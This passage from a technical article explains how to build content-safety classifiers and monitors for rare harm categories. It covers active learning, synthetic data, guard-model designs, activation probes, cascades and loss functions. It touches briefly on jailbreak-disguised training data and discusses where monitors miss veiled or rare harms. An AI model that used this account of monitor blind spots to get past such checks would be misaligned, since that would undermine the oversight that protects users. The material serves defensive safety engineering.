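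Veiled threats can then come only from the random part, which will include one about once in 28 rounds if it contains 600 texts. Meanwhile, explicit threats accumulate in the training data. If the developers also choose their test examples by score, measured recall will keep rising while the monitor continues to miss every veiled threat.

Random texts are still worth including because they reveal overlooked harms that are fairly common. If 1% of traffic belonged to a missed kind of harm, 600 random texts would contain about six examples. To find a rare variety of a rare category, though, developers need a search method that doesn't depend on the classifier.

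Developers can search the pool by similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. Starting from a single veiled threat, perhaps one that a user reported, developers can retrieve and label the 200 closest texts. If ten are veiled threats, the yield is 5%, compared with 0.006% for random sampling. The results may be less useful if the embedding mostly captures the topic, since the closest texts could then be harmless questions about temples.

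Diversity sampling, a related method, selects texts from different clusters. Markov and colleagues left it out because of the computation required, so their experiment doesn't show how much it would improve their loop.

Experts can also supply starting points that a general classifier would miss. In finance, for instance, a "haircut" is a reduction applied to an asset's value to allow for risk, so someone asking how to hide large haircuts is asking for help with deception. For *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected technical terms in finance, medicine and law from Wikipedia. After automatic filtering, three annotators reviewed the rest and kept 2,646 terms by majority vote. GPT-4o then wrote harmful prompts around each term, and the team made harmless ones from Wikipedia articles on the same subjects.

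The resulting guard model outscored WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on responses in a test set labelled by experts in these fields. Part of that lead may come from the model's familiarity with this kind of data, because the training and test sets belong to the same purpose-built collection.

Training data can miss the same harms as the classifier used to select it. For the rest of the ExpGuard data, Choi and colleagues took real conversations from two public collections and used labels from OpenAI's moderation service to balance harmful and harmless ones. Harmful conversations that the service doesn't recognise could enter the dataset only by chance. Zhang and Ren's repair has a similar problem, since people checked only the log items that the old detector had flagged.

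### Writing examples with a language model

Examples of some harms are scarce even in data collected for safety work. Zhang and Ren note that self-harm made up less than 1% of the roughly 10,200 prompts used to train the original Llama Guard. Generated examples can fill such gaps, and OpenAI used them for several purposes in its 2022 classifier.

The team needed some data before active learning could begin, but public examples of self-harm or graphic violence were hard to find. It therefore wrote templates for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and filled the blanks with random details to make the output more varied. One of the resulting prompts was for a forum post about self-harm, told from a friend's point of view by a teenage girl, with some writing errors and the word "camera". The prompt also excluded the phrase "self-harm" so that a classifier trained on the posts could not just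 rely on that phrase. The team used these texts to train both the first version of the model and the annotators.

Some subcategories were still nearly empty after several rounds of active learning, so the team prompted a language model with real harmful examples and asked for more like them. People then labelled the generated texts and inspected them for bias. Markov and colleagues report a clear improvement but don't say how large. This method gives the classifier more variations on known cases, so it probably does little for kinds of harm that nobody has found yet.

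Generated texts can also correct a specific mistake. Earlier versions of the classifier labeled the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The team responded with templates such as "[subject] is selfish", and filled the blank with either a demographic group or an object such as "black blanket". The sentences about groups are hateful and those about objects are harmless, although they share most of their words. To tell them apart, the classifier has to learn that neither the group nor the insult is enough by itself to make a sentence hateful.

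### What synthetic data achieved on production traffic

Markov and colleagues tested the value of this material by training on three datasets of increasing size. The first had about 90,000 public examples, the second added 69,000 curated synthetic examples, and the third added another 60,000 labelled texts from production. The table gives the AUPRC on production traffic, averaged over three training runs:

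| Category | Public data | With synthetic data | With synthetic and production data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Threatening hate | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
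| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples improved performance on hate considerably, but performance on self-harm stayed close to zero and performance on graphic violence got worse. Much of the curated data seems to have been the contrasting sentences about demographic groups, so it isn't surprising that hate benefited most. The result is therefore only weak evidence that equally careful synthetic data wouldn't help with self-harm.

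Adding production data raised the score in every category, and the self-harm score rose from 0.086 to 0.621. A team choosing between generating another 60,000 texts and labelling 60,000 well-selected ones from its own traffic should probably label the traffic. The experiment doesn't show whether the synthetic examples were still useful once production data was added, because no model was trained on only public and production data.

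The exact scores for rare categories are not very reliable. The validation set had about 5,500 production texts. If the team drew them at random, about 14 would have involved graphic violence and about five self-harm, so the drop in graphic violence from 0.165 to 0.093 could easily be due to chance. Repeating the training three times doesn't reduce this uncertainty, since the team scored every run on the same few cases. The gain from production data is more convincing because it is large and appears in all eight categories.

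Unlabelled production traffic can also help. In domain-adversarial training, a second small network is trained to distinguish public texts from production texts using the classifier's internal representations. The classifier is trained to label harm correctly while making the two sources hard to distinguish, so it relies less on quirks of the public data. For models trained on public data, adding 100,000 unlabelled production texts in this way raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281 and the graphic violence score from 0.165 to 0.453. Once labelled production data was available, the method added almost nothing to the self-harm score and slightly lowered the hate score.

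OpenAI also tried generating synthetic data in bulk. The team produced twice as many texts as its labelled training set contained. It took the labels from the prompts without checking the texts, so anything GPT-3 wrote in response to a request for harmful text counted as harmful. Adding these texts made the classifier worse. Earlier studies had found such data helpful, but Markov and colleagues note that many of those studies started with only a handful of labels. Wrong labels probably do more damage when a team already has a large set of good ones.

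### Training data generated from written rules

Some recent classifiers rely far more on synthetic data than OpenAI's did in 2022. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method Anthropic developed to keep its models from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The method starts with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden, and explaining high-school chemistry is permitted.

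A language model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests writes questions for each item on the list, followed by harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals. The developers then translate and paraphrase the texts, and disguise some of them with known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. To reduce false alarms, they also add harmless texts from contractors, but no production data. When a new danger appears, they can change the list and generate a new dataset.

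In automated tests of a version for chemical weapons, a model protected by these classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds excluded from training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. On real traffic, the classifiers raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million requests. Nearly all of these were presumably false alarms, because very few can have concerned chemical weapons. This rate is low enough for a product, but it is almost four times the 0.1% rate that produced mostly false alarms in the earlier worked example.

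These results partly conflict with OpenAI's experience in 2022, when classifiers trained without production data did badly on production traffic and bulk synthetic data lowered performance. Better language models, the written rules for harmless content, and the filtering may explain some of the difference. The teams also measured different things. OpenAI's scores reflect how well a classifier ranked real harmful texts from users. Sharma and colleagues measured false alarms on real traffic and detection on deliberately constructed attacks, so their 95% does not estimate recall for the rare harmful requests that ordinary users make.

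*HaloGuard 1.0* uses the same approach, with steps to make the generated texts more realistic. Language models tend to write tidier, more explicit and longer prompts than real users do, and a classifier can learn to recognise this style instead of the harm. The HaloGuard pipeline therefore bases each new prompt on the length, tone and vocabulary of an existing one. It also sets the requested length below the target, because the models usually write more than requested.

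HaloGuard pairs harmful and harmless texts for every harmful subcategory, following the same principle as OpenAI's "black blanket" sentences. About 65% of the final dataset is harmless, and most of those harmless texts come close to a forbidden topic.

The smaller HaloGuard model had an average F1 of 90.9% on seven public benchmarks, with a false positive rate of 4.3%. The developers used some prompts from the training portions of benchmarks as examples for their synthetic texts. This is legitimate, but it could make the model perform better on these benchmarks than on an operator's own traffic.

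Stepanov and Smechov generated difficult examples for Opir by repeatedly modifying harmful prompts until existing safety models failed to recognise them. A panel of language models then checked that the prompts were still harmful. They call the results "hard negatives", a term that usually refers to harmless texts that look harmful, so anyone reusing the data should check the labels. Because the method selects prompts that other classifiers miss, it may uncover some of the blind spots that ordinary active learning misses, but it is limited to harms that a language model generates.

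Opir's training data also included harmless texts about sensitive subjects, but apparently too few like the prompts in OR-Bench. On the largest part of that benchmark, Opir's biggest model assigned the correct category to only 50% of the prompts, compared with 73% for GLiGuard. Stepanov and Smechov plan to add similar prompts to the next training set.

Opir's results also suggest that a gap remains between training data and real conversations. Opir's training data included part of WildGuard's training set, and its largest model had an F1 of 0.98 on WildGuard's test prompts, compared with 0.86 for NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard. But on the toxicity labels of ToxicChat, a benchmark made from real users' conversations with a chatbot, Opir scored 0.83 and the NVIDIA model 0.85.

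## Choosing the kind of classifier

Once a team has a list of categories and some labelled examples, it must choose what kind of model to train. The main designs differ in whether they give a score for each category, how much work adding a category takes, and what they cost to run on every message. For rare categories, these properties often matter more than small differences in scores on public benchmarks, most of which test only whether a text is harmful at all.

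### A shared model with one head per category

Markov and colleagues built OpenAI's 2022 classifier from a small GPT model, a network pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). They replaced its prediction layer with eight small networks, called heads, one for each category. The shared body of the model processes the text once and condenses it into a list of numbers. Each head turns that list into 256 intermediate values, and then into a single score.

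An alternative to separate heads is a single output network that produces all eight scores. Markov and colleagues found that separate heads were better at avoiding interference between categories and needed fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They give no figures for this comparison, so the size of the benefit is unknown, but interference is plausible because all the categories in a joint network share the same intermediate values. At the label rates of OpenAI's actively selected texts, a training batch of 256 would contain about 65 texts with sexual content and fewer than two with threatening hate. Training would mostly adapt the shared values to sexual content, and an adjustment that helps there could remove information needed to detect threatening hate. Separate heads reduce this interference but don't eliminate it, because all eight still share the body.

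To add a category, developers attach a new head and train it on labelled examples. If they leave the body unchanged, the other scores do not change and the existing thresholds remain valid. Retraining the body may work better for the new category, but it changes every score. In either case, the new head adds little computation at run time. If the body produces a list of 768 numbers, a typical size for a small model, each head has about 197,000 parameters, compared with roughly 100 million in the body.

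Some developers don't train the body. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that the Singapore government uses for text in the country's mix of languages. A commercial embedding model turns each text into 3,072 numbers, and the team trains only the heads, six for categories and one for an overall safe/unsafe verdict. The training set has only 26,207 texts.

In a pilot on texts in Singlish, Singapore's mixture of English and other languages, training the category heads took 60 seconds on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 took 16 hours on a data-centre GPU. Their F1 scores for the safe/unsafe decision were similar on the team's own test set (82.9 for the heads and 82.1 for Llama Guard), but Llama Guard did better on a separate Singlish benchmark (89.8, compared with 85.8).

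The data and the embedding mattered much more than the type of classifier. With the same architecture, training on Singaporean comments gave an average F1 of 80.3, and training on public English datasets gave 45.3. Replacing the embedding model with the next best one lowered F1 on the Singlish benchmark from 88.1 to 64.2.

Heads can also enforce a relation between categories. Each LionGuard category head gives one score for harm of any severity and another for severe harm, which can never exceed the first. The same arrangement would prevent a monitor from reporting sexual content involving minors without also reporting sexual content. Otherwise the heads work independently, whereas a classifier chain uses each category's prediction as an input for the next.

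The overall head's output conflicts with the category heads' outputs on about 4% of benchmark texts. Tan and colleagues keep the overall head because it improves the safe/unsafe decision. But in a monitor for rare categories, a "safe" result from the overall head should not cancel a high score in one category, since the overall head learned mostly from common harms.

### An encoder that reads the category names

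GLiGuard, the guard model with 0.3 billion parameters, has no separate head for each category. Zaratiana and colleagues put the category names into the model's input instead:

1. The software writes out the names of the labels, each with a special marker in front, and adds the text to be judged.
2. An encoder, a network in which every token can draw on every other token, processes the whole sequence in one pass.
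3. The model takes the numbers it has computed at each label's marker, which now reflect both the label and the text.
4. One small network, shared by all the labels, turns each set of numbers into a single value. For harm categories, a sigmoid function converts this value into a score between 0 and 1.

GLiGuard has a separate sigmoid for each of its 14 harm categories, so several scores can be high at once. But GPT-4.1 assigned only one category to each unsafe sample in the training data, so GLiGuard probably underreports overlapping harms.

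In principle, an operator can add a category by writing a new name and description. During training, the developers randomly left out 15% of the labels, which prepares the model for shorter lists of categories but not for unfamiliar ones. Zaratiana and colleagues leave testing the model on other category schemes to future work, so an operator should expect to fine-tune it for a new category, or at least test it carefully.

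GLiGuard converts its scores into a verdict with fixed rules:

- A harm category applies if its score is at least 0.5. If no label reaches 0.5, the one with the highest score applies.
- If any harm category applies, the text counts as unsafe, even if the model's separate safe/unsafe output is "safe".
- A detected jailbreak strategy can also make a prompt unsafe, but the default configuration leaves this rule out.
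- If the model detects that a response is a refusal, the response counts as safe.

The harm-category override can catch texts that the safe/unsafe output misses, but it can never remove a false alarm. It raised F1 by 4.3 points on SimpleSafetyTests and 3.2 on HarmBench, two tests that focus on clearly harmful prompts. On responses, gains and losses cancelled out and the average stayed at 82.7. Adding the jailbreak rule to the override lowered the average on prompts from 87.7 to 87.3.

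Every category adds its own false alarms to the verdict. Real traffic is mostly harmless, so the override will cause more false alarms there than on these tests. Zaratiana and colleagues report that GLiGuard wrongly labelled a question about the worst part of family gatherings as hate, and one about asking someone on a date as sexual content.

The rule for scores below 0.5 makes this worse. Suppose a text scores 0.38 for "benign", 0.41 for violence and less than 0.1 for everything else. The text counts as unsafe because violence has the highest score, even though no label reaches the threshold. An operator who cares about rare categories should ignore these rules and use the individual scores, which GLiGuard already computes.

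GLiGuard is fast because it needs only one pass through a small model. On an A100 GPU, it took 26 milliseconds for a text of 64 tokens and 73 milliseconds for one of 1,024. Qwen3Guard-8B, a guard model that generates its answer as text, took 426 and 486 milliseconds for the same lengths. In batches of 16 texts, GLiGuard could process a million texts of 256 tokens in about 1.1 hours, compared with 14.6 hours for Qwen3Guard-8B.

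These figures may exaggerate the difference. The larger models ran on a general-purpose library rather than software optimised for serving them. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard also processed no more texts per second in large batches than in small ones, which suggests a problem with the setup.

### A generative guard that writes category codes

Llama Guard and similar classifiers are language models fine-tuned to write a verdict. The prompt contains the conversation and a list of categories. The model writes "safe", or it writes "unsafe" and then the codes of the categories that apply. It writes this answer one token at a time, choosing each token according to probabilities that add up to one across all possible tokens.

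An operator with access to these probabilities can use the probability of "unsafe" as an overall score. Scores for individual categories are harder to get, because only one code can come first. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of writing "unsafe" about a threat against a religious group. If it does, the first code has a 70% chance of being violence and a 25% chance of being hate. When violence comes first, the model adds hate 80% of the time.

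The probability that hate is the first code is 0.9 × 0.25, or about 0.23, but the probability that it is among the first two codes is 0.9 × (0.25 + 0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.73. An operator who used the first figure as the hate score would seriously underestimate the probability of hate. Calculating the second figure requires following every sequence of codes that could contain hate, which quickly becomes impractical with 14 categories.

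A simpler solution is to ask about one category at a time and use the probability of "yes". ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, already outputs a single "yes" or "no", which makes it faster than models that generate longer outputs. With 14 categories, however, the operator has to ask 14 questions about every text. Placing the text before the question saves some of this computation, because the model can process the text once and reuse the result.

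Adding a category can take just one more line in the prompt, but the model may not apply the new definition well. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes Llama Guard and ShieldGemma as models with built-in definitions of what is unsafe. Fine-tuning on new examples is safer, though it takes far longer than training a head.

### A reasoning model that reads a written policy

gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of models that OpenAI released in 2025 for classifying text under a policy written by the operator. Anyone can download and run them. The operator supplies the policy and the text, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before giving a label. It can also explain its decision and cite the rule it used, which helps people who review difficult cases.

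OpenAI recommends giving each policy four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate it, and a few examples close to the boundary. Early tests suggest that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, although the models can handle about 10,000. A team can add a category by writing another policy, and can try it immediately without training the model.

According to the guide, using several policies at once causes a small but meaningful loss of accuracy. On OpenAI's own test, the larger model got every label right for only 46.3% of texts. Running each policy separately avoids this loss but requires more computation. With 14 policies of 500 tokens each and a text of 250 tokens, a combined run has 7,250 input tokens, while separate runs have 10,500 in total. Separate runs also require 14 rounds of reasoning instead of one.

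The guide also suggests stating which policy takes priority when a text violates several. This helps in choosing a single penalty, but a monitor that tracks each category should report every violation.

The model also gives a label instead of a score, so the operator can't adjust a threshold. One of the guide's output formats has a confidence field with the value "high", but this is just another word the model writes. An operator could run the model ten times and count how often it reports a violation. That takes ten times as much compute and gives only 11 possible scores, which is too coarse for the very low false positive rates that rare categories need.

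OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges two limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. First, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can perform better. The user guide puts the number in the thousands, so the number of examples that makes training worthwhile probably varies between categories. Second, the models can take too much time and computing power to run on all of a platform's content. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what its internal version of the model checks, and sometimes lets the model finish checking after the user has received an answer.

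Published scores are consistent with the first limit. On ToxicChat, the two models had F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.799, below the 0.83 and 0.85 of the trained guard models from Opir and NVIDIA. OpenAI used a short handwritten prompt for this test, so some of the gap may reflect different definitions of toxicity. The 20-billion-parameter version did about as well as the 120-billion-parameter one, so it is the more sensible choice for this kind of work.

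### Probes on the monitored model's activations

While a language model processes a text, it computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations instead of the text. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a learned constant, and *σ* is the sigmoid function. Each category needs its own *w* and *b*. With 4,000 activations per token, adding a category means learning 4,001 numbers, without changing the other probes.

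Probes need little extra compute because they reuse activations the monitored model has already computed. Operators need access to those activations, and customers of a commercial chatbot usually don't have it. Developers also need to retrain probes when the model changes, because the same activations may no longer mean the same thing.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic trained probes to detect requests for information about biological weapons (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). They used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The best linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model.

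The team also retrained the last layer of a copy of the model, reusing the original model's computation for all the earlier layers. This performed as well as a separate classifier that would add about 25% to the compute required. In the study's illustrative figures, the retrained layer adds 4.25% and a simple probe about 0.1%. The actual figures depend on model details that Anthropic keeps confidential.

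A probe also needs a way to combine its token scores into one score for the whole text. Suppose ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 0.95 for harm and the rest score 0.02. The average is only 0.03, too low to reveal the harmful passage. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used a moving average, in which each new token counts for half and the average so far counts for the other half. The final score is the highest value this average reaches, which is about 0.95 in the example.

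Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found the same problem in probes for harmful cybersecurity requests. Their selected probe gives more weight to relevant tokens, averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. They compared it with Gemini models that received a written classification prompt:

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary coding prompts | False alarms, harmless security questions | Missed harmful requests, short prompts | Missed harmful requests, very long prompts |
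|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, simple average | 1.05% | 11.41% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% | 8.58% | 6.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.71% | 16.01% | 13.42% |

The selected probe performs almost as well as the language models at less than one ten-thousandth of their cost. But it misses 26% of harmful requests that develop over several messages, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

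Even a false-positive rate of 0.7% would mean 7,000 false alarms per million coding prompts. Coding prompts resemble cybersecurity requests more than ordinary conversation does, so the rate on general traffic may be lower. But a probe this imprecise is better suited to selecting texts for further checks than to blocking users.

Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. Choosing a better type of probe improved results much more than choosing a better starting point. Both this study and Anthropic's concentrate on a single kind of harm with plenty of training data, so they provide little evidence of how well a set of probes would separate 14 categories, some with only a few dozen examples.

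### Cascades

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the compute needed to screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic used a cascade, which puts a classifier that needs little compute in front of one that needs more. It started from a single large classifier that assesses each response together with its prompt, which used about 50% more compute than the separate input and output classifiers of its earlier system.

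Their first cascade used a small language model to screen every conversation. It passed about 10% of traffic to a second model that used roughly three times as much compute. If checking one conversation with the large model takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes an average of about 0.33 units for the first stage plus 0.1 for the second, or 0.43. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that, so reducing its compute is the best way to save more.

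This cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the original single classifier, although a newer second-stage model accounted for a threefold reduction by itself. The final version replaced the first-stage language model with a linear probe. When the probe escalates a conversation, the system combines a probe's score with that of a larger classifier. This version reduced compute by another factor of eight, for a total reduction of more than 40 times.

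Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computing cost of running Claude Opus 4. The first-generation classifiers added 23.7%.

The paper's abstract gives a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. The introduction describes the same figure as the share of traffic flagged in a shadow deployment, which normally means the classifier scores real conversations without blocking any. At that rate, the system would flag 500 conversations per million, compared with 3,800 extra refusals per million for the earlier system. The earlier system's figure is based on only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, so the true improvement could be anywhere from about fivefold to twelvefold.

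### What a cascade does to a rare category

A harmful text has to pass both stages before the monitor flags it. The recall of the whole cascade is therefore the first stage's recall multiplied by the share of the escalated cases that the second stage catches. Suppose the first stage works well on a common harm but poorly on a rare one:

| | Common category | Rare category |
|---|---|---|
| True cases per million texts | 10,000 | 170 |
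| Caught by the first stage | 9,500 (95%) | 102 (60%) |
| Caught by the second stage | 8,550 (90% of 9,500) | 92 (90% of 102) |
| Overall recall | 85.5% | 54% |

Even a perfect second stage would find only 102 of the 170 rare cases, because the other 68 never reach it. Measuring both categories together would hide these misses, since their combined recall is 85%.

Low recall also limits precision. If the cascade raises 500 false alarms for the rare harm per million texts, 92 of its 592 flags are correct, or about 16%. That is barely better than the 13% in the earlier example, where the monitor had 90% recall but twice as many false alarms.

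The solution is to give each category its own score in the first stage and escalate a text if any score exceeds that category's threshold. Suppose a lower threshold for the rare category raises its first-stage recall from 60% to 95% but sends another 2% of all traffic to the second stage. The category's recall across both stages rises from 54% to 85.5%. At the prices of Anthropic's first cascade, the total cost rises from 0.43 to 0.45, or less than 5%. If the first stage is a nearly free probe, the increase is closer to 20%, because the second stage accounts for almost all of the cost.

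The first stage of a cascade can also decide both low-scoring and high-scoring texts by itself. In the Gemini study, the system accepts prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores and sends the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Another setting cost about one-fiftieth as much as Flash alone and still had a lower error. For a rare category, sending the highest-scoring texts to the second stage as well would be safer, because most of them may be false alarms.

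In Anthropic's earlier study of probes, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also found that a cascade sometimes performed slightly better than its strongest classifier alone. They think this happens because the two classifiers make different mistakes, so the first stage removes some harmless texts that the second would have flagged. This advantage disappears if the first stage also removes many true cases.

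### Choosing a design for the available labels

The following table compares the designs:

| Design | Score for each category | Adding a category | Speed and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model with heads | Yes | Label examples and train a new head | One pass through a small model |
| Encoder that reads category names | Yes | Add a name and description, then test and probably fine-tune | One pass; 26 to 73 ms for GLiGuard |
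| Generative guard model | Difficult to obtain | Edit the prompt and probably fine-tune | Usually slower; 426 to 486 ms for Qwen3Guard-8B |
| Reasoning model with a written policy | No, only a label | Write a policy | Slow and expensive, because it reasons before answering |
| Probes on activations | Yes | Label examples and train a new probe | Almost free if the operator runs the monitored model |

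When a category has no labelled examples, a reasoning model with a written policy is the best classifier to start with. It can search a sample of traffic for cases that people then check. Suppose it has 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate on 200,000 texts, 34 of which contain the rare harm. It would flag about 27 of them along with about 2,000 false alarms, so people would read about 2,000 texts instead of 200,000. An encoder such as GLiGuard could search with less compute, but there is less reason to trust it with an unfamiliar category.

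With tens of examples, the reasoning model is probably still the best judge. The team can put a few borderline examples in the policy and keep the rest for testing. It can also train a simple head or probe for the first stage of a cascade, with a low threshold so that this stage misses few true cases. A linear probe with 4,000 weights can fit 30 examples perfectly without learning anything that helps it classify new ones, so its score shouldn't decide a case alone.

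Once the team has thousands of good examples, a trained classifier is the better choice for most traffic. Separate heads for each category are a sensible default because they give adjustable scores and let the team add categories without disturbing the old ones. Companies that run their own models can add probes with little extra computation. A generative guard model makes most sense when its categories already match the operator's and a yes/no answer is enough.

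A monitor can use different designs for different categories. It could use heads for established categories and a reasoning model for a new one, until people have checked enough of the reasoning model's decisions to train a head for the new category.

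## Training when a category has few positive examples

When a category is rare, almost all the labelled texts for training its head are negative examples. With standard training, the head can reach a low error by giving every text a low score. Developers can change the training procedure so that the few positive examples count for more. The head can also benefit from what the rest of the model has learned about more common harms.

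### Why standard training neglects rare categories

During training, a loss function measures how far the model's scores are from the labels, and each step adjusts the model to reduce the loss. The usual choice for a multi-label classifier is binary cross-entropy, added up over all *K* categories:

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\,y_k \log p_k + (1-y_k)\log(1-p_k)\,\big]$$

Here *p* is the score for a category, and the label *y* is 1 if the category applies to the text and 0 if it doesn't. The sigmoid function computes *p* from a raw number called the logit. For each text, training corrects the logit in proportion to the gap between the score and the label. A harmless text with a score of 0.1 gets a downward correction of 0.1, and a harmful text with the same score gets an upward correction of 0.9.

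Threatening hate makes up 0.67% of OpenAI's actively selected texts, so a batch of 256 contains about 1.7 positive examples. It makes up 0.03% of the random sample, so only one batch in 13 contains any. When training starts, all scores are near 0.5, so every text causes an about equally large correction. With the actively selected texts, downward corrections outnumber upward ones by about 150 to one, and the model soon gives every text a score of about 0.0067.

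At that point the category's average loss is only 0.040 per text, compared with 0.57 for sexual content, which makes up 25.53% of the same sample. Perfect predictions could reduce each loss only to zero, so training the shared body of the model to recognise sexual content can reduce the total loss about 14 times as much as training it to recognise the rarer category. For a category with 0.03% positive examples, the ratio is about 200.

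Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, describe the same problem in image recognition, where a detector may check 100,000 regions of a picture and find objects in only a few. They made training more stable by starting the model with a low score for the rare class, such as 0.01. For a category at 0.67%, this means setting the constant in the head's final layer to about −5. This requires no extra computation and avoids many large downward corrections early in training, but it doesn't give the positive examples any more weight.

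### Class weights and oversampling

The simplest way to give positive examples more influence is to multiply their loss by a weight *w*:

$$L = -\,w\,y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

To give positives and negatives equal total weight, *w* must be 148 for a category with 0.67% positives and 3,332 for one with 0.03%. Weights this large are risky when labels are unreliable. One harmless text mislabelled as a threat would count as much as 3,332 correctly labelled harmless texts.

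Developers often use milder weights, such as the square roots of these values (12 and 58). Class-balanced weights use the formula (1 − β)/(1 − βⁿ), where *n* is the number of positive examples and β is slightly below 1. With β = 0.99, a category with 10 examples gets about ten times the weight of one with 1,000, instead of 100 times.

Weights may also achieve little in a large model. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues point out in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (2020) that a model with zero training loss still has zero loss after reweighting. A pretrained network can easily memorise 40 threats, and a larger weight then does not push it to learn anything more general. Weighting also inflates the scores, so developers have to recalibrate them afterwards.

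Oversampling repeats the positive examples instead of weighting them, with much the same average effect. It spreads the positives over more batches, so training avoids long stretches with no positives followed by one very large update. But raising a category from 0.03% to 20% of the training data would mean repeating every positive about 830 times, which risks the classifier memorising them.

Undersampling removes negatives instead. Raising the share of positives from 3.7% to 20% this way discards about 85% of the harmless texts. That seems unwise for a rare category, where the classifier needs a very low false positive rate and therefore many harmless training examples.

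### Repeating a text repeats all its labels

In multi-label data, oversampling one category can also add examples of another. Suppose a dataset has 2,000 hateful texts, and its only threats are 40 of those texts. To balance the two categories, the developers draw 2,000 texts from each, repeating the threatening ones. The hate label now appears 4,000 times, because every threatening text is also hateful. The threat label appears 2,040 times, because the hateful draws include the 40 threats. Hate is therefore still about twice as common as threats, and threats have grown from 2% to 51% of the hate head's positive examples.

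Class weights avoid this problem at the level of the heads, because raising the weight in the threat head's loss leaves the hate head's loss unchanged. For developers who do resample, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution-Balanced Loss for Multi-Label Classification in Long-Tailed Datasets*, propose a correction. If *n* is the number of examples with a given label, the weight of a text for category *i* is:

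$$r_i = \frac{1/n_i}{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{labels of the text}} 1/n_j}$$

A threatening text gets a weight of 0.98 for threats and 0.0196 for hate. Its 2,040 appearances then count as 2,000 examples of threats and 40 examples of hate, which restores the hate head's original mixture of examples. In practice the correction is weaker, because Wu and colleagues smooth the weights to keep them from getting too close to zero.

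The test used 1,909 photographs containing 80 kinds of object, where rare objects often appear beside common ones. Scores are mean average precision, which is close to AUPRC averaged over classes. Resampling alone raised the score for rare classes from 24.3 to 41.7 but lowered it for common classes from 48.5 to 47.6. Resampling with the correction gave 45.3 for rare classes and 48.8 for common classes.

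### Reducing the influence of easy negatives

Most harmless texts are easy. A request for a pancake recipe teaches a threat classifier almost nothing, but a million of them can still dominate its training. Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues introduced, shrinks the loss of every example that the model already gets right:

$$L = -\,y\,(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p-(1-y)\,p^{\gamma}\log(1-p)$$

With γ = 2, a harmless text with a score of 0.1 has a loss 100 times smaller than under cross-entropy. The drawback is that positives also lose influence as the model gets better at them. Ben-Baruch, Ridnik and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetric Loss For Multi-Label Classification*, argue that this wastes scarce examples, and treat positives and negatives differently:

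$$L = -\,y\,(1-p)^{\gamma_+}\log p-(1-y)\,p_m^{\gamma_-}\log(1-p_m),\qquad p_m=\max(p-m,\,0)$$

The two values of γ control how much the loss down-weights positives and negatives that the classifier already scores correctly. The margin *m* removes negatives with very low scores from the loss. In the paper's image experiments, γ₊ = 0 worked best, which leaves positives with ordinary cross-entropy.

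The following table shows the size of the correction each loss produces for the same texts. The last row is for a batch with 254 of the easy negatives and two of the hard positives.

| | Cross-entropy | Focal loss (γ = 2) | Asymmetric loss (γ₊ = 0, γ₋ = 2, m = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy negative, score 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.0029 | 0.0007 |
| Hard positive, score 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Half-learned positive, score 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
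| Positives' share of all corrections | 6% | 72% | 90% |

Hard positives influence training under both losses. The losses differ noticeably once a positive's score reaches 0.6, where focal loss has cut that example's influence by more than half.

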